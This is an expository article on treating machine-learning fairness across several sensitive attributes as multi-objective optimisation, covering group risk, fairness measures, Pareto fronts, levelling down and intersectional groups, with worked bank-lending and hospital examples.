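# Fairness across several sensitive attributes as multi-objective optimisation

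## Sensitive attributes, groups and Pareto optimality

Fairness in machine learning concerns how automated decisions affect different groups of people, such as women and men or the old and the young. Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics that deals with minimising several quantities at once, where the best solution for one is usually not the best for the others. Fairness becomes a problem of this kind when a single model has to serve several groups. A change that lowers the model's error on one group may raise it on another, and someone then has to decide how much of an increase for one group is acceptable for a given reduction for the other.

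A bank might decide on loans using a model that predicts from applicants' income, employment and past debts who will repay. The bank also has reason to monitor how its decisions differ by sex and age. Sex and age are *sensitive attributes* here, meaning characteristics on which unequal treatment is a concern. *The Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a US Department of Justice summary of the law of the same name, lists the attributes that the law covers for American lenders as race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and receipt of public assistance.

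### Marginal and intersectional groups

Suppose that 1,000 people apply, and that the bank sorts them by both attributes.

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Women | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Both sexes | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The totals in the margins count the *marginal groups*, each made up of everyone with the same value of one attribute. These groups are men, women, people under 60, and people of 60 and over. The four inner cells count the *intersectional groups*, each made up of everyone with the same values of both attributes, such as women of 60 and over. Every applicant belongs to two marginal groups, one for each attribute, but only one intersectional group.

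Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, use the term "intersectional bias" for unfairness that involves several attributes together, and describe it as the more challenging form. One reason is that the approval rate of all women is an average over younger and older women, so rates can be equal by sex and by age but still differ between subgroups defined by both, such as older women and older men.

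The number of intersectional groups is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) gives the example of three genders and three kinds of employment, which make nine groups. *APFEx* (2025), a method for intersectional fairness, also forms groups from the Cartesian product, which is every combination of one value from each attribute. If the bank added an attribute with six values to its sex and age bands, it would have 24 groups instead of four.

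### Loss, group risk and standard training

A *classifier* is a function h that takes what is known about a person, X, and returns a prediction of an outcome, Y. For the bank, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay and Y = 0 means the applicant would default. Many classifiers return a probability, and the bank then approves everyone whose probability is above some threshold. Ŷ is the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval.

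A *loss* ℓ is the penalty for one prediction, given the true outcome. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. The two kinds of mistake can carry different penalties. A bank, for example, may set a higher penalty for a loan that goes bad than for a good customer turned away. Other losses score the predicted probability itself. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) uses two of these, the Brier score and cross-entropy. If a model gives an applicant a 0.8 chance of repaying and she repays, her Brier score (the squared gaps between prediction and truth, summed over both outcomes) is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and her cross-entropy is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If she defaults, the figures rise to 1.28 and about 1.61, because both losses penalise confident mistakes heavily.

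*Group risk* is the average loss on the members of one group. With A for the group a person belongs to, the risk of classifier h on group a is

rₐ(h) = E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | A = a ],

where E stands for the average and the bar means "among those with". *Standard training*, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation, looks for the classifier with the smallest average loss over all the data and pays no regard to groups. Group sizes come in all the same, because when the groups do not overlap the overall average splits into

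E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) ] = Σₐ Pr(A = a) · rₐ(h).

Standard training weights each group's risk by the group's share of the data, and these shares can be very unequal. In one experiment on hospital records, Martinez and colleagues formed eight groups, the largest with 56.7% of the sample and the smallest with 0.4%. A fall in the largest group's risk therefore gets about 140 times the weight of an equal fall in the smallest group's.

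### Three measures of group fairness

Much of the fairness literature compares groups by rates of decisions rather than by group risk. Three such comparisons are common. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the second and third as alternatives to the first. In each formula, a and b stand for any two groups.

*Demographic parity* requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

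The bank approves the same share of applicants in every group.

*Equal opportunity* requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1).

Among people who would repay, the bank approves the same share in every group.

*Equalised odds* requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The bank approves the same share of those who would repay, and also the same share of those who would default.

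A *disparity* is the gap between the two sides of such an equation. Invented figures for the 1,000 applicants show how much the measures can differ.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay | 480 | 240 |
| Approved among these | 432 (90%) | 216 (90%) |
| Would default | 120 | 160 |
| Approved among these | 36 (30%) | 48 (30%) |
| Approved in all | 468 (78%) | 264 (66%) |
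| Wrong decisions | 84 (14%) | 72 (18%) |

This classifier meets equalised odds exactly, and therefore equal opportunity too, but it misses demographic parity by 12 percentage points. In both groups the bank wrongly refuses 10% of good payers and wrongly approves 30% of defaulters. The group risk, taken here as the error rate, is still higher for women because defaulters make up a larger share of them.

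Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity, both of which go back to earlier work by Dwork and others. First, a bank can satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in another, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen unintentionally when training data on the second group are scarce. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. A perfect classifier would approve 80% of the men in the table and 60% of the women, missing parity by 20 points. Equalised odds always permits a perfect classifier, but it is calculated from recorded outcomes. If those are biased, the groups' true error rates may differ even when the measured rates are equal.

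All three measures need only the counts in a table like the one above. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they ignore the features and the model's inner workings. An outsider can therefore check a model that its owner keeps secret. However, the measures give the same result for two situations with the same counts, even if the reasons behind those counts differ in ways that most people would find relevant to fairness.

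A gap in approval rates does not by itself breach US credit law either. The link between the two has weakened. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided in April 2026 to stop using disparate impact, the statistical analysis of lending outcomes, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

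With more than two groups, there are several gaps to keep small. One can compare every pair of groups, or compare each group with a single reference group, as *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* does. For the bank's four intersectional groups, using a reference group reduces the number of comparisons from six to three. It is also a looser constraint, because if each group may differ from the reference group by up to five points, two of the others may differ from each other by up to ten.

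### Dominance and the Pareto front

The bank now has four classifiers to choose from and judges them by two objectives, the error rate on men and the error rate on women. Disparities could also be objectives, but that would change the problem. Classifier 3 is the one from the previous table.

| Classifier | Risk, men | Risk, women | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | Pareto optimal |
| 2 | 13% | 16% | Pareto optimal |
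| 3 | 14% | 18% | Dominated: 2 is better for both groups |
| 4 | 16% | 16% | Dominated: 2 is better for men and equal for women |

A classifier h *dominates* another classifier h′ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. That is, rₐ(h) ≤ rₐ(h′) for every group a, with strict inequality for at least one group. A classifier is *Pareto optimal* if no available classifier dominates it. The *Pareto front* is the set of objective values that the Pareto-optimal classifiers reach. In this example, it consists of the two points (10%, 20%) and (13%, 16%).

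Classifier 1 does not dominate Classifier 3, since it is worse for women. Classifier 3 is still not Pareto optimal, because being dominated by one other classifier is enough to rule it out. Classifier 4 is the only one of the four with equal risks, but it is also dominated. A bank that moved from Classifier 2 to Classifier 4 would close the gap by making three more mistakes per hundred men, without improving results for women. Martinez and colleagues describe a Pareto-optimal classifier as one that does no unnecessary harm.

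The *ideal point* consists of the best value each objective could reach if it were optimised alone. Some papers, including that of Martinez and colleagues, call it the utopia point. In the table it is (10%, 16%), which combines the men's risk under Classifier 1 with the women's risk under Classifier 2. None of the four classifiers reaches it. If one did, it would dominate all the others, and the bank would have no trade-off to make.

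Pareto optimality rules out Classifiers 3 and 4 but does not rank 1 and 2, so the bank still has to choose between them. Moving from 1 to 2 adds 18 wrong decisions among the 600 men and removes 16 among the 400 women. Standard training would select Classifier 1, which makes 140 mistakes against 142. If half the applicants had been men and half women, with each group's risks unchanged, it would have selected Classifier 2, whose average error would then be 14.5% against 15%. The usual method therefore selects a point on the Pareto front according to the make-up of the data. Choosing on a different basis requires a further principle, for instance that the worst-off group should do as well as possible.

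Pareto optimality also depends on which classifiers are available and which groups are considered. A new feature or a more flexible model could produce a fifth classifier that dominates both of the current Pareto-optimal ones. Dividing a group can also change which classifiers are dominated. For example, Classifier 2 might err on 14% of the 300 younger women and 22% of the 100 older women, while Classifier 3 errs on 20% and 12%. Their error rates for all women would still be 16% and 18%. But with three groups as objectives, Classifier 2 would no longer dominate Classifier 3, which is much better for older women, and choosing between them would involve a trade-off.

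### The datasets that recur

Research on these questions often uses the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 558 articles published between 2014 and mid-2021, found that the most used were Adult (118 uses), COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35).

- Adult holds 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
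- COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk tool of that name scored in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict a new arrest within two years.
- German Credit describes 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict who paid every instalment on time.
- MIMIC-III, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, released, contains the records of 38,597 adult intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012, and fairness studies use it to predict deaths.
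- The American Community Survey goes to about 3.5 million US households a year, and Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, turned its answers into prediction tasks on income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting, all with age, race and sex recorded.

The three older datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, have faults that affect comparisons between groups. Ding and colleagues found that the $50,000 threshold in Adult is at the 76th percentile of income for the whole population, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Nearly 90% of people in those two groups fall below it, so their labels are easy to predict. A logistic regression was right for 92.7% of the women and 85% of people overall. Models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups, so Adult is an odd dataset for studying such groups. COMPAS records arrests, which depend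 on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. In German Credit, the applicants' sex cannot be recovered, because the same code is used for single men and for women who are married, separated or divorced. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that many studies still used sex from this dataset as a sensitive attribute, even after a corrected description had appeared.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias Begins with Data* that current studies still commonly rely on the same three datasets, and they offer a corpus of 44 as a remedy. To test how much the choice of data matters, they ran seven fairness methods and an unmodified baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attributes, five times each, for 5,440 trained models. No method was consistently the best, and the ranking of the seven shifted considerably from one combination to the next.

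## Which quantities are the objectives

In the bank example, the two objectives were the error rates on men and on women. Researchers have chosen the objectives for fairness problems in at least three ways, and a classifier that is Pareto optimal under one choice may be dominated under another.

### The risk of every group

Martinez and colleagues make each group's risk an objective. If there are K groups, and H is the set of available classifiers, the problem is

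min over h in H of ( r₁(h), r₂(h), …, r_K(h) ).

Neither the average loss over all the data nor any disparity between groups is an objective here. Group size does not affect dominance, so a classifier that is the best available for only 0.4% of the patients can still be Pareto optimal.

The groups can be marginal or intersectional, and they need not be purely demographic. In the experiment on hospital records, the eight groups combine age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Martinez and colleagues included death because standard training did badly on patients who died. Standard training was 89.5% accurate over all patients but only 19.0% accurate on the worst-served group.

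### Prediction loss and a disparity for each attribute

Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, keep the average loss as one objective and add a disparity for each sensitive attribute. With m attributes, the problem is

min over h in H of ( L(h), D₁(h), …, D_m(h) ),

where L(h) is the average loss, and

D_k(h) = max over a, b of | Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A_k = a) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A_k = b) |

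is the largest gap in approval rates between any two values of attribute k. The bank would have three objectives: its loss, the gap by sex and the gap by age. A gap in another rate, such as the one in equal opportunity, can take the place of the gap in approvals.

These gaps are awkward to minimise. Training usually improves a model through many small adjustments, but an approval rate stays still and then jumps when somebody crosses the threshold. Liu and Vicente therefore use a smooth substitute. Their model gives person j a score sⱼ and approves everyone with a score of at least zero. For an attribute with two values, coded aⱼ = 0 or 1 and with average ā, the substitute is the squared covariance between attribute and score,

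( (1/N) Σⱼ (aⱼ − ā) sⱼ )²,

where N is the number of people. This is zero exactly when both groups have the same average score, which does not guarantee equal approval rates. If three men score 1, 1 and −2 and three women score −1, −1 and 2, both averages are zero, but the model approves two of the men and one of the women.

*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses a substitute that stays closer to the real approval rate. It counts a person with score s as tanh(3 · max(0, s)) of an approval, which is 0 for a negative score, 0.29 for a score of 0.1, 0.91 for 0.5 and almost 1 for scores above 1. The disparity is the difference between the two groups' averages of this value. The paper adds a tenth of the prediction loss to each disparity, because a model could otherwise bring the disparity to zero by giving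 everyone the same answer.

### Prediction loss and one intersectional disparity

*APFEx* also starts from the prediction loss, but it measures disparity between intersectional groups and combines all the gaps into one number:

min over h in H of ( L(h), D(h) ), with D(h) = 2 / (G(G − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} | Mᵢ(h) − Mⱼ(h) |.

G is the number of intersectional groups, and Mᵢ is the approval rate in group i, or the approval rate among those in the group who would repay. D is the average gap in M over all G(G − 1)/2 pairs of groups. There are two objectives regardless of the number of groups, although a note under the paper's own definition lists one objective per attribute instead.

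The average gap over pairs of groups becomes less sensitive to one badly treated group as the number of groups grows. Suppose a model approves 50% of one group and 70% of every other. With the bank's four groups, the average gap is 10 points. With 24 groups it is 1.7 points, though the first group is no better off. The largest gap is 20 points in both cases. *APFEx* trains on the average gap but reports the largest one in its intersectional tests.

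### The same classifiers on different fronts

The table below shows Classifier 1 from the bank example and two new ones. For simplicity, there are as many men as women, and the disparity is the gap between their error rates.

| Classifier | Risk, men | Risk, women | Average loss | Gap | If group risks are the objectives | If loss and gap are the objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10 points | Pareto optimal | Pareto optimal |
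| 5 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points | Dominated by 1 | Pareto optimal |
| 6 | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 25 points | Pareto optimal | Dominated by 1 |

Classifier 5 makes twice as many mistakes on men as Classifier 1 and the same number on women, so Classifier 1 dominates it when the objectives are the group risks. When the objectives are average loss and gap, neither dominates the other, because Classifier 1 has the lower loss and Classifier 5 has the smaller gap. Classifier 6 has the lowest risk for men of the three, so it is Pareto optimal when the men's risk is an objective, but Classifier 1 has both a lower average loss and a smaller gap. Each Pareto front therefore includes a classifier that the other excludes.

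The fronts also give a decision-maker different information. On the Adult dataset, Liu and Vicente found that a model could nearly eliminate the disparity between women and men while losing about 1.5 points of accuracy. That loss is averaged over everyone, so it does not show whether the extra mistakes fall on men, women or both. A front of group risks would show this directly.

Measuring disparity across intersectional groups instead of separately for each attribute also changes which classifiers dominate others. Suppose two classifiers have the same loss, and both approve men and women at equal rates and younger and older people at equal rates, but only one approves all four intersectional groups at equal rates. The two tie on every objective when each attribute has its own disparity, but the classifier with equal rates across all four groups dominates when the objectives use the intersectional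 disparity.

### Levelling down

Replacing Classifier 1 with Classifier 5 would be *levelling down*, which means closing a disparity by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone. Raising the lower risk shrinks the gap as much as reducing the higher risk by the same amount, so an objective that contains only the gap has the same value after either change.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this fault is widespread. Most work in the field, they write, takes fairness to mean reducing gaps between groups while keeping as much of the original accuracy as possible, and many of the resulting measures achieve parity by worsening performance. One of their examples is cancer screening. Suppose a system detects 90% of cancers in men and 80% in women. Its owner can equalise the rates by making it miss ten more of every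 hundred cancers in men. Those men lose early treatment, and no additional cancers are detected in women.

The extreme case is a classifier that gives everyone the same answer. It has zero disparity on all three measures of group fairness, so only a classifier with zero disparity and lower loss can dominate it. This useless classifier can therefore be Pareto optimal when the objectives are loss and disparity.

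Some published results look like this. On Adult, *APFEx* reports zero disparities at an accuracy of about 76%, against 83% for a model without fairness objectives. About 76% of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would match both figures. On German Credit, for one of the two attributes, it reports no disparity and an accuracy of 70.5%, with no variation over ten runs. This is close to the 70% accuracy of a model that predicts that every applicant is a good risk. Adding some prediction loss to the disparity, as Padh and colleagues do, makes constant predictions score worse but does not rule out levelling down. If the error rate stands in for their loss, the disparity objective becomes 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 points for Classifier 1 and 0 + 2 = 2 points for Classifier 5, and Classifier 5 is still Pareto optimal.

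Martinez and colleagues prove a general result about equal risks. Let h* be the minimax Pareto classifier, which is the Pareto-optimal classifier whose worst group risk is smallest, and let R be that worst risk. Let h₌ be any available classifier with the same risk for every group. Then, for every group a,

rₐ(h₌) ≥ R ≥ rₐ(h*).

No group has a lower risk under the equal-risk classifier h₌ than under h*, the classifier with the smallest worst-group risk, R, on the Pareto front. If the common risk of h₌ were below R, then h₌, or some Pareto-optimal classifier that dominates it, would have a worst-group risk below R, which contradicts the definition of h*. The common risk is therefore at least R, while every group's risk under h* is at most R.

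The middle term is useful when groups must have equal risk. Starting from h*, one can worsen the results of the better-served groups until every group's risk is R. The resulting classifier is at least as good for every group as any other equal-risk classifier in H. Martinez and colleagues let policymakers decide whether to do this. The lemma compares only classifiers in H, though, and better information about the worse-served group could enlarge H and reduce the gap without harming anyone.

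On the hospital data, Martinez and colleagues adjusted their minimax classifier to equalise accuracy across groups, using a post-training method from Hardt, Price and Srebro. The largest gap between groups fell from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but accuracy on the worst-served group also fell slightly, from 72.6% to 72.0%, and the average over the eight groups dropped from 78.3% to 72.3%. A hospital could not have used the adjusted classifier, because the adjustment requires each patient's group, which depends on whether the patient will die.

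Closing a gap can help the worst-served group instead of levelling down. The same adjustment, applied to a model from an earlier fairness method, raised that group's accuracy from 32.0% to 51.5%. Liu and Vicente found something similar in the COMPAS data. Their most accurate model wrongly predicted a new offence for 35% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 17.5% of the white ones. Bringing the covariance to zero changed these rates to 28% and 23%, a trade-off between groups in which black defendants gained and white defendants lost. The lemma concerns what can still be gained once the worst-served group is doing as well as the available classifiers allow.

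*Pareto-Efficient Fairness for Skewed Subgroup Data* (2019) observes that when outcomes are distributed very unevenly, equality constraints on intersectional groups can lower performance without benefiting any group. Its method tries to avoid this harm while still reducing disparity, by looking for the point closest to equality on the Pareto front of group performances. *What is Fair?* (2019), a longer paper on the method, accepts that the result may conflict with strict equality.

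Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints instead, which set a floor for every group. For cancer screening, the constraint could be

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) ≥ 0.85 for every group a,

where Y = 1 means that the patient has cancer and Ŷ = 1 that the system flags it. Making the system worse for men does nothing to meet the women's constraint. A floor on one rate is not enough by itself, though, because a system that flagged every patient would satisfy it. The cost of false alarms has to enter somewhere else.

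### What can be said for closing the gap

Levelling down is also an old objection in political philosophy to the view that inequality is bad in itself. Someone who holds that view can say that Classifier 5 is worse than Classifier 1 overall but better in one respect. Equality is then one value among several, and the example shows only that other values can outweigh it. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill argues that people often misunderstand the objection, and that we must explain how inequality is bad before we can determine the scope of egalitarian principles.

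That explanation matters for the choice of objectives. If a persistent gap marks women out as lesser customers, then closing it benefits women in a way their error rate doesn't measure, and the change is not pure levelling down. This argument is harder to make about missed cancers. Other egalitarians care less about the gap than about how it arose. If a hospital's system is worse for women because nobody collected enough data on them, the hospital has wronged women, and the obvious remedy is to collect the data, since detecting fewer cancers in men would not correct that wrong.

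A different defence applies to scarce goods, where one person's loss can be another's gain. The classifier that met equalised odds in the bank example approved 468 men and 264 women. Suppose the bank could fund only those 732 loans. At an equal approval rate of about 73%, it would lend to 439 men and 293 women, so 29 loans would pass from men to women. Error rates could rise in both groups if the men who lost loans were good payers and most of the women who gained them were not. If the objectives were group risks, this would count as harm to both groups, even though 29 more women received loans. The same defence applies to university places, but usually not to cancer detection, unless follow-up scans are in short supply.

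Mittelstadt and colleagues consider both defences and conclude that research on fair machine learning does not carry out the measurement and analysis that would justify levelling down in a particular case. This seems right for results that consist only of an accuracy and a disparity, because those two figures do not show whether any group gained. The choice of objectives also matters to anyone who thinks equality may be worth a loss to some people. They have reason to consider classifiers like Classifier 5, which a front of group risks excludes from the start.

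### Labels and access to the attributes

Group risk measures agreement with the recorded outcomes, so it is only as reliable as those records. Martinez and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels are trustworthy and unaffected by discrimination. Liu and Vicente warn that labels may be biased.

Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay a loan. In the past, the bank declared women in default after one missed payment and men after three, so it recorded 60 of the men but only 50 of the women as good payers. One classifier follows these records exactly and approves 60 men and 50 women. Another approves the 120 people who would repay. Measured against the records, the group risks for men and women are (0%, 0%) for the first classifier and (0%, 10%) for the second. With group risks as the objectives, the first classifier dominates the second, even though it rejects 10 women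 who would repay.

If the objectives are loss and the gap in approval rates (demographic parity), neither classifier dominates. The one that copies the records has no loss and a gap of 10 points, while the correct one has a loss of 5% and no gap. The correct classifier stays on the front because approval rates do not depend on labels. Equal opportunity does depend on them, and it would not help detect the errors in the records here, because both classifiers approve everyone whom the records list as a good payer and so have a gap of zero. However, demographic parity is not a general solution to bad records, because of its own conflict with perfect prediction.

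All of these methods need the sensitive attributes during training, but in different forms. Martinez and colleagues require one group label per person. Methods that measure a separate disparity for each attribute can use separate samples, such as one that records sex and another that records age. *APFEx* needs each person's full combination of attributes, although it allows for uncertain membership by letting someone count partly towards a group.

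The methods also differ in whether the model needs the sensitive attributes once it is in use. The classifiers of Martinez and colleagues can work without them, and those of Liu and Vicente use only non-sensitive features. *APFEx* defines its model as a function of the features and lists the sensitive attributes separately. Padh and colleagues include the attributes among the model's inputs, so a lender that may not base its decisions on sex could not use their model in that form. Liu and Vicente point out that leaving an attribute out does not make a model fair, because the model can often infer it from the other features.

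## When groups compete for the same classifier

A classifier gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. Suppose older applicants repay more often than younger ones with the same income, employment and past debts. A bank that does not know their ages must make the same prediction for all of them, and a prediction that is accurate for the older applicants is too high for the younger ones. With no limits on data or on the form of the model, groups compete only where their members have the same features but different chances of repaying.

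### The best predictor for weighted group risks

To characterise the best compromise, Martinez and colleagues give each group's risk a weight μₐ, with the weights adding up to 1, and look for the classifier that minimises the weighted sum Σₐ μₐ rₐ(h). If data are unlimited and the classifier can take any form, as they assume, every Pareto-optimal classifier minimises such a sum for some choice of weights, so one formula describes the whole front.

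The derivation is shortest for squared error, (Y − h(X))², which is half the Brier score when there are two outcomes. Let qₐ(x) be the true repayment rate among members of group a with features x. If the model predicts v for these people, their average squared error is

qₐ(x)(1 − v)² + (1 − qₐ(x))v² = qₐ(x)(1 − qₐ(x)) + (v − qₐ(x))².

The prediction affects only the last term. Let p(x | a) stand for how common the features x are in group a. The part of the weighted sum that depends on v is then

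Σₐ μₐ p(x | a)(v − qₐ(x))²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best prediction:

h(x) = Σₐ μₐ p(x | a) qₐ(x) / Σₐ μₐ p(x | a).

This is an average of the groups' repayment rates. A group counts for more if its weight is larger or if the features x are more common among its members. When each weight equals the group's share of the data, as in standard training, the formula gives the overall repayment rate for people with features x.

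Averaging the squared error over all members of a group splits the group's risk into two parts:

rₐ(h) = E[ qₐ(X)(1 − qₐ(X)) | A = a ] + E[ (h(X) − qₐ(X))² | A = a ].

The first part is noise, which no classifier using the same features can remove. The second is the extra loss from sharing a predictor with other groups, which is zero if the classifier predicts the group's own rate for every member. Cross-entropy has the same best predictor and a similar split, in which the noise is an entropy and the extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

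### Two groups that look identical

Suppose all applicants have the same features, and that 80% of the older ones and 40% of the younger ones would repay. The noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for older applicants and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for younger ones.

| Weight on older applicants | Prediction | Risk, older | Risk, younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
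| 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The ideal point is (0.16, 0.24), but no single prediction reaches it. With equal weights, sharing a prediction raises each group's risk by 0.04. A weight of 0.25 on the older applicants makes both risks equal to 0.25. This prediction is Pareto optimal and minimises the worst-group risk, since any other prediction leaves one of the groups above 0.25.

Minimising the worst-case risk and equalising the groups' risks are incompatible if the repayment rates are 90% for older applicants and 60% for younger ones. The noise is then 0.09 for older applicants and 0.24 for younger ones, so the younger applicants' risk cannot go below 0.24. A prediction of 0.6 achieves that minimum and gives older applicants a risk of 0.18, so it minimises the worst-case risk. Equal risks require a prediction of 0.5, which is lower than either group's repayment rate and raises both risks to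 0.25. This is levelling down, and it leaves the younger applicants slightly worse off too.

When everyone has the same features, the older group's risk minus the younger group's is (q_old − q_young)(1 − 2v), which is zero only at v = 0.5. Equal risks are therefore Pareto optimal exactly when 0.5 lies between the two repayment rates, which explains the difference between the two cases.

### What removes the competition

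Martinez and colleagues identify two conditions under which the front shrinks to the ideal point.

In the first case, the outcome does not depend on the group once the features are known. Older and younger people with the same features then repay at the same rate, so qₐ(x) is the same for every a, and its weighted average over groups is the same whatever the weights.

In the second case, the features identify the group. If only older people have features x, then p(x | a) is zero for younger people, and the formula returns the older group's own rate. A pension income and a long credit history may be enough to identify the group, even if age is not a feature. The loss from sharing a classifier falls towards zero as the features predict age more accurately.

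Neither condition makes the group risks equal, because the noise can still differ between groups. If the bank in the example learns everyone's age, it reaches group risks of (0.16, 0.24), which still differ by 0.08.

Whether groups compete also depends on the loss. If the bank counts wrong decisions instead of squared errors, a prediction only has to fall on the correct side of 50%. Groups with repayment rates of 90% and 60% then no longer compete, because approval is the best decision for both. Groups with rates of 80% and 40% still compete, because approval is best for the first group and rejection is best for the second.

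### How the inputs shape the front

In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) treat the gap between two groups' risks as an objective alongside the risks themselves. They call the set of undominated outcomes the fairness-accuracy frontier.

Its shape depends on which group has the lower risk under each group's best classifier. The inputs are *group-balanced* if each group has the lower risk under its own best classifier, and *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower risk under both. In the example with rates of 80% and 40%, older applicants have the lower risk at a prediction of 0.8 and younger ones at 0.4, so the inputs are balanced. With rates of 90% and 60%, older applicants have the lower risk at both 0.9 and 0.6, so the inputs are skewed.

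Liang and colleagues prove that with balanced inputs the frontier is the Pareto front of group risks. Reducing the gap in a way that harms both groups is then pointless, because some other classifier achieves the same or a smaller gap with lower risks. With skewed inputs the frontier also includes a stretch where both risks rise as the gap falls. In the example this stretch runs from (0.18, 0.24) to (0.25, 0.25). The published version, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), states that lowering accuracy for both groups in the name of fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed.

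"Justified" here means that someone with a consistent preference for lower risks and smaller gaps could choose it. Liang and colleagues do not say that anyone should. Some people do have this preference. In an experiment they cite on dividing money, 31% of the subjects chose more equal allocations that left everyone with less.

Skew is likely when the features mean the same thing for both groups but measure one of them less accurately. For example, a hospital may keep better records on rich patients than on poor ones. If the groups differ in their average outcomes but are equally noisy, squared error gives balanced inputs. When outcomes do not depend on the group given the features, one classifier is best for both groups. But unless that classifier also has the smallest possible gap, the inputs are skewed and every further reduction in the gap raises both risks.

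Liang and colleagues tested this on two hospital datasets. The first has 48,784 patient records, used to predict which patients will have more than six chronic conditions in the following year. The classifier trained for black patients was wrong for 4.2% of black patients and 1.9% of white patients, and the one trained for white patients was wrong for 4.9% and 1.8%, respectively. Both classifiers were more accurate for white patients, so the inputs are skewed. Part of the gap arises because the outcome is rarer among white patients, since a rule that flags nobody is wrong for about 6% of black patients and 2% of white patients. The second dataset has 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, used to predict who will return to hospital. All four error rates for women and men were between 39.3% and 39.4%, and there was almost no conflict of any kind.

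### Excluding group identity

Knowing each person's group changes the frontier. Liang and colleagues show that when the classifier may treat the groups separately, the worse-off group has its lowest possible risk everywhere on the frontier, so narrowing the gap raises only the better-off group's risk. In the example with rates of 80% and 40%, a bank that knows ages can reach (0.24, 0.24), which is better than the (0.25, 0.25) available to a bank that does not.

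Often, however, the person who cares about the gap does not choose the classifier. A regulator may control which inputs a bank or hospital can use, but the bank or hospital then builds the most accurate classifier it can from them. In Liang and colleagues' model, the regulator can ban an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. Under mild conditions, completely withholding group identity is worse for every regulator who wants lower risks and smaller gaps if and only if the other inputs are strictly balanced. Inputs are strictly balanced when each group is strictly better off than the other at its own best point.

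The two examples show why balance matters. With rates of 80% and 40%, a bank that knows ages can improve on every point of the front available without them. With 90% and 60%, the point (0.18, 0.24) is on the front whether or not the bank knows ages, so a regulator who prefers that point loses nothing from a ban on using age.

When group identity is unavailable, banning another input can be the best choice. Liang and colleagues imagine a medical test that is always right for one group and right 60% of the time for another of the same size. Half of each group has the condition, so without the test a hospital errs on 50% of both groups. With it, the error rates are 0% and 40%. A regulator that cares only about the gap in error rates would ban the test. If the regulator can treat the groups differently, it can add noise to the first group's results until they are also right only 60% of the time.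 Both groups then have an error rate of 40%, which is better for everyone than the ban.

Adding such noise is still levelling down compared with using the unaltered test. Liang and colleagues find that, when the regulator's preferences are a weighted sum of the risks and the gap, adding the noise is best only if the weight on the gap is at least as large as the weight on the better-off group's risk. Otherwise the regulator should release everything. They apply the argument to university admissions in the United States, where universities may no longer use race as an input. A policymaker who cares enough about equality may then have reason to exclude test scores too, although the same policymaker would have kept them in some form if race were available.

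### Group-specific thresholds

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, describe the front for a different pair of objectives, the decision-maker's utility and a fairness score. Each combination of decision and outcome has one payoff for the decision-maker and another for the person affected. The fairness score is a single number computed from the groups' average benefits, such as the gap between two groups or the average benefit of the worst-off group. Decision rules may depend on the group.

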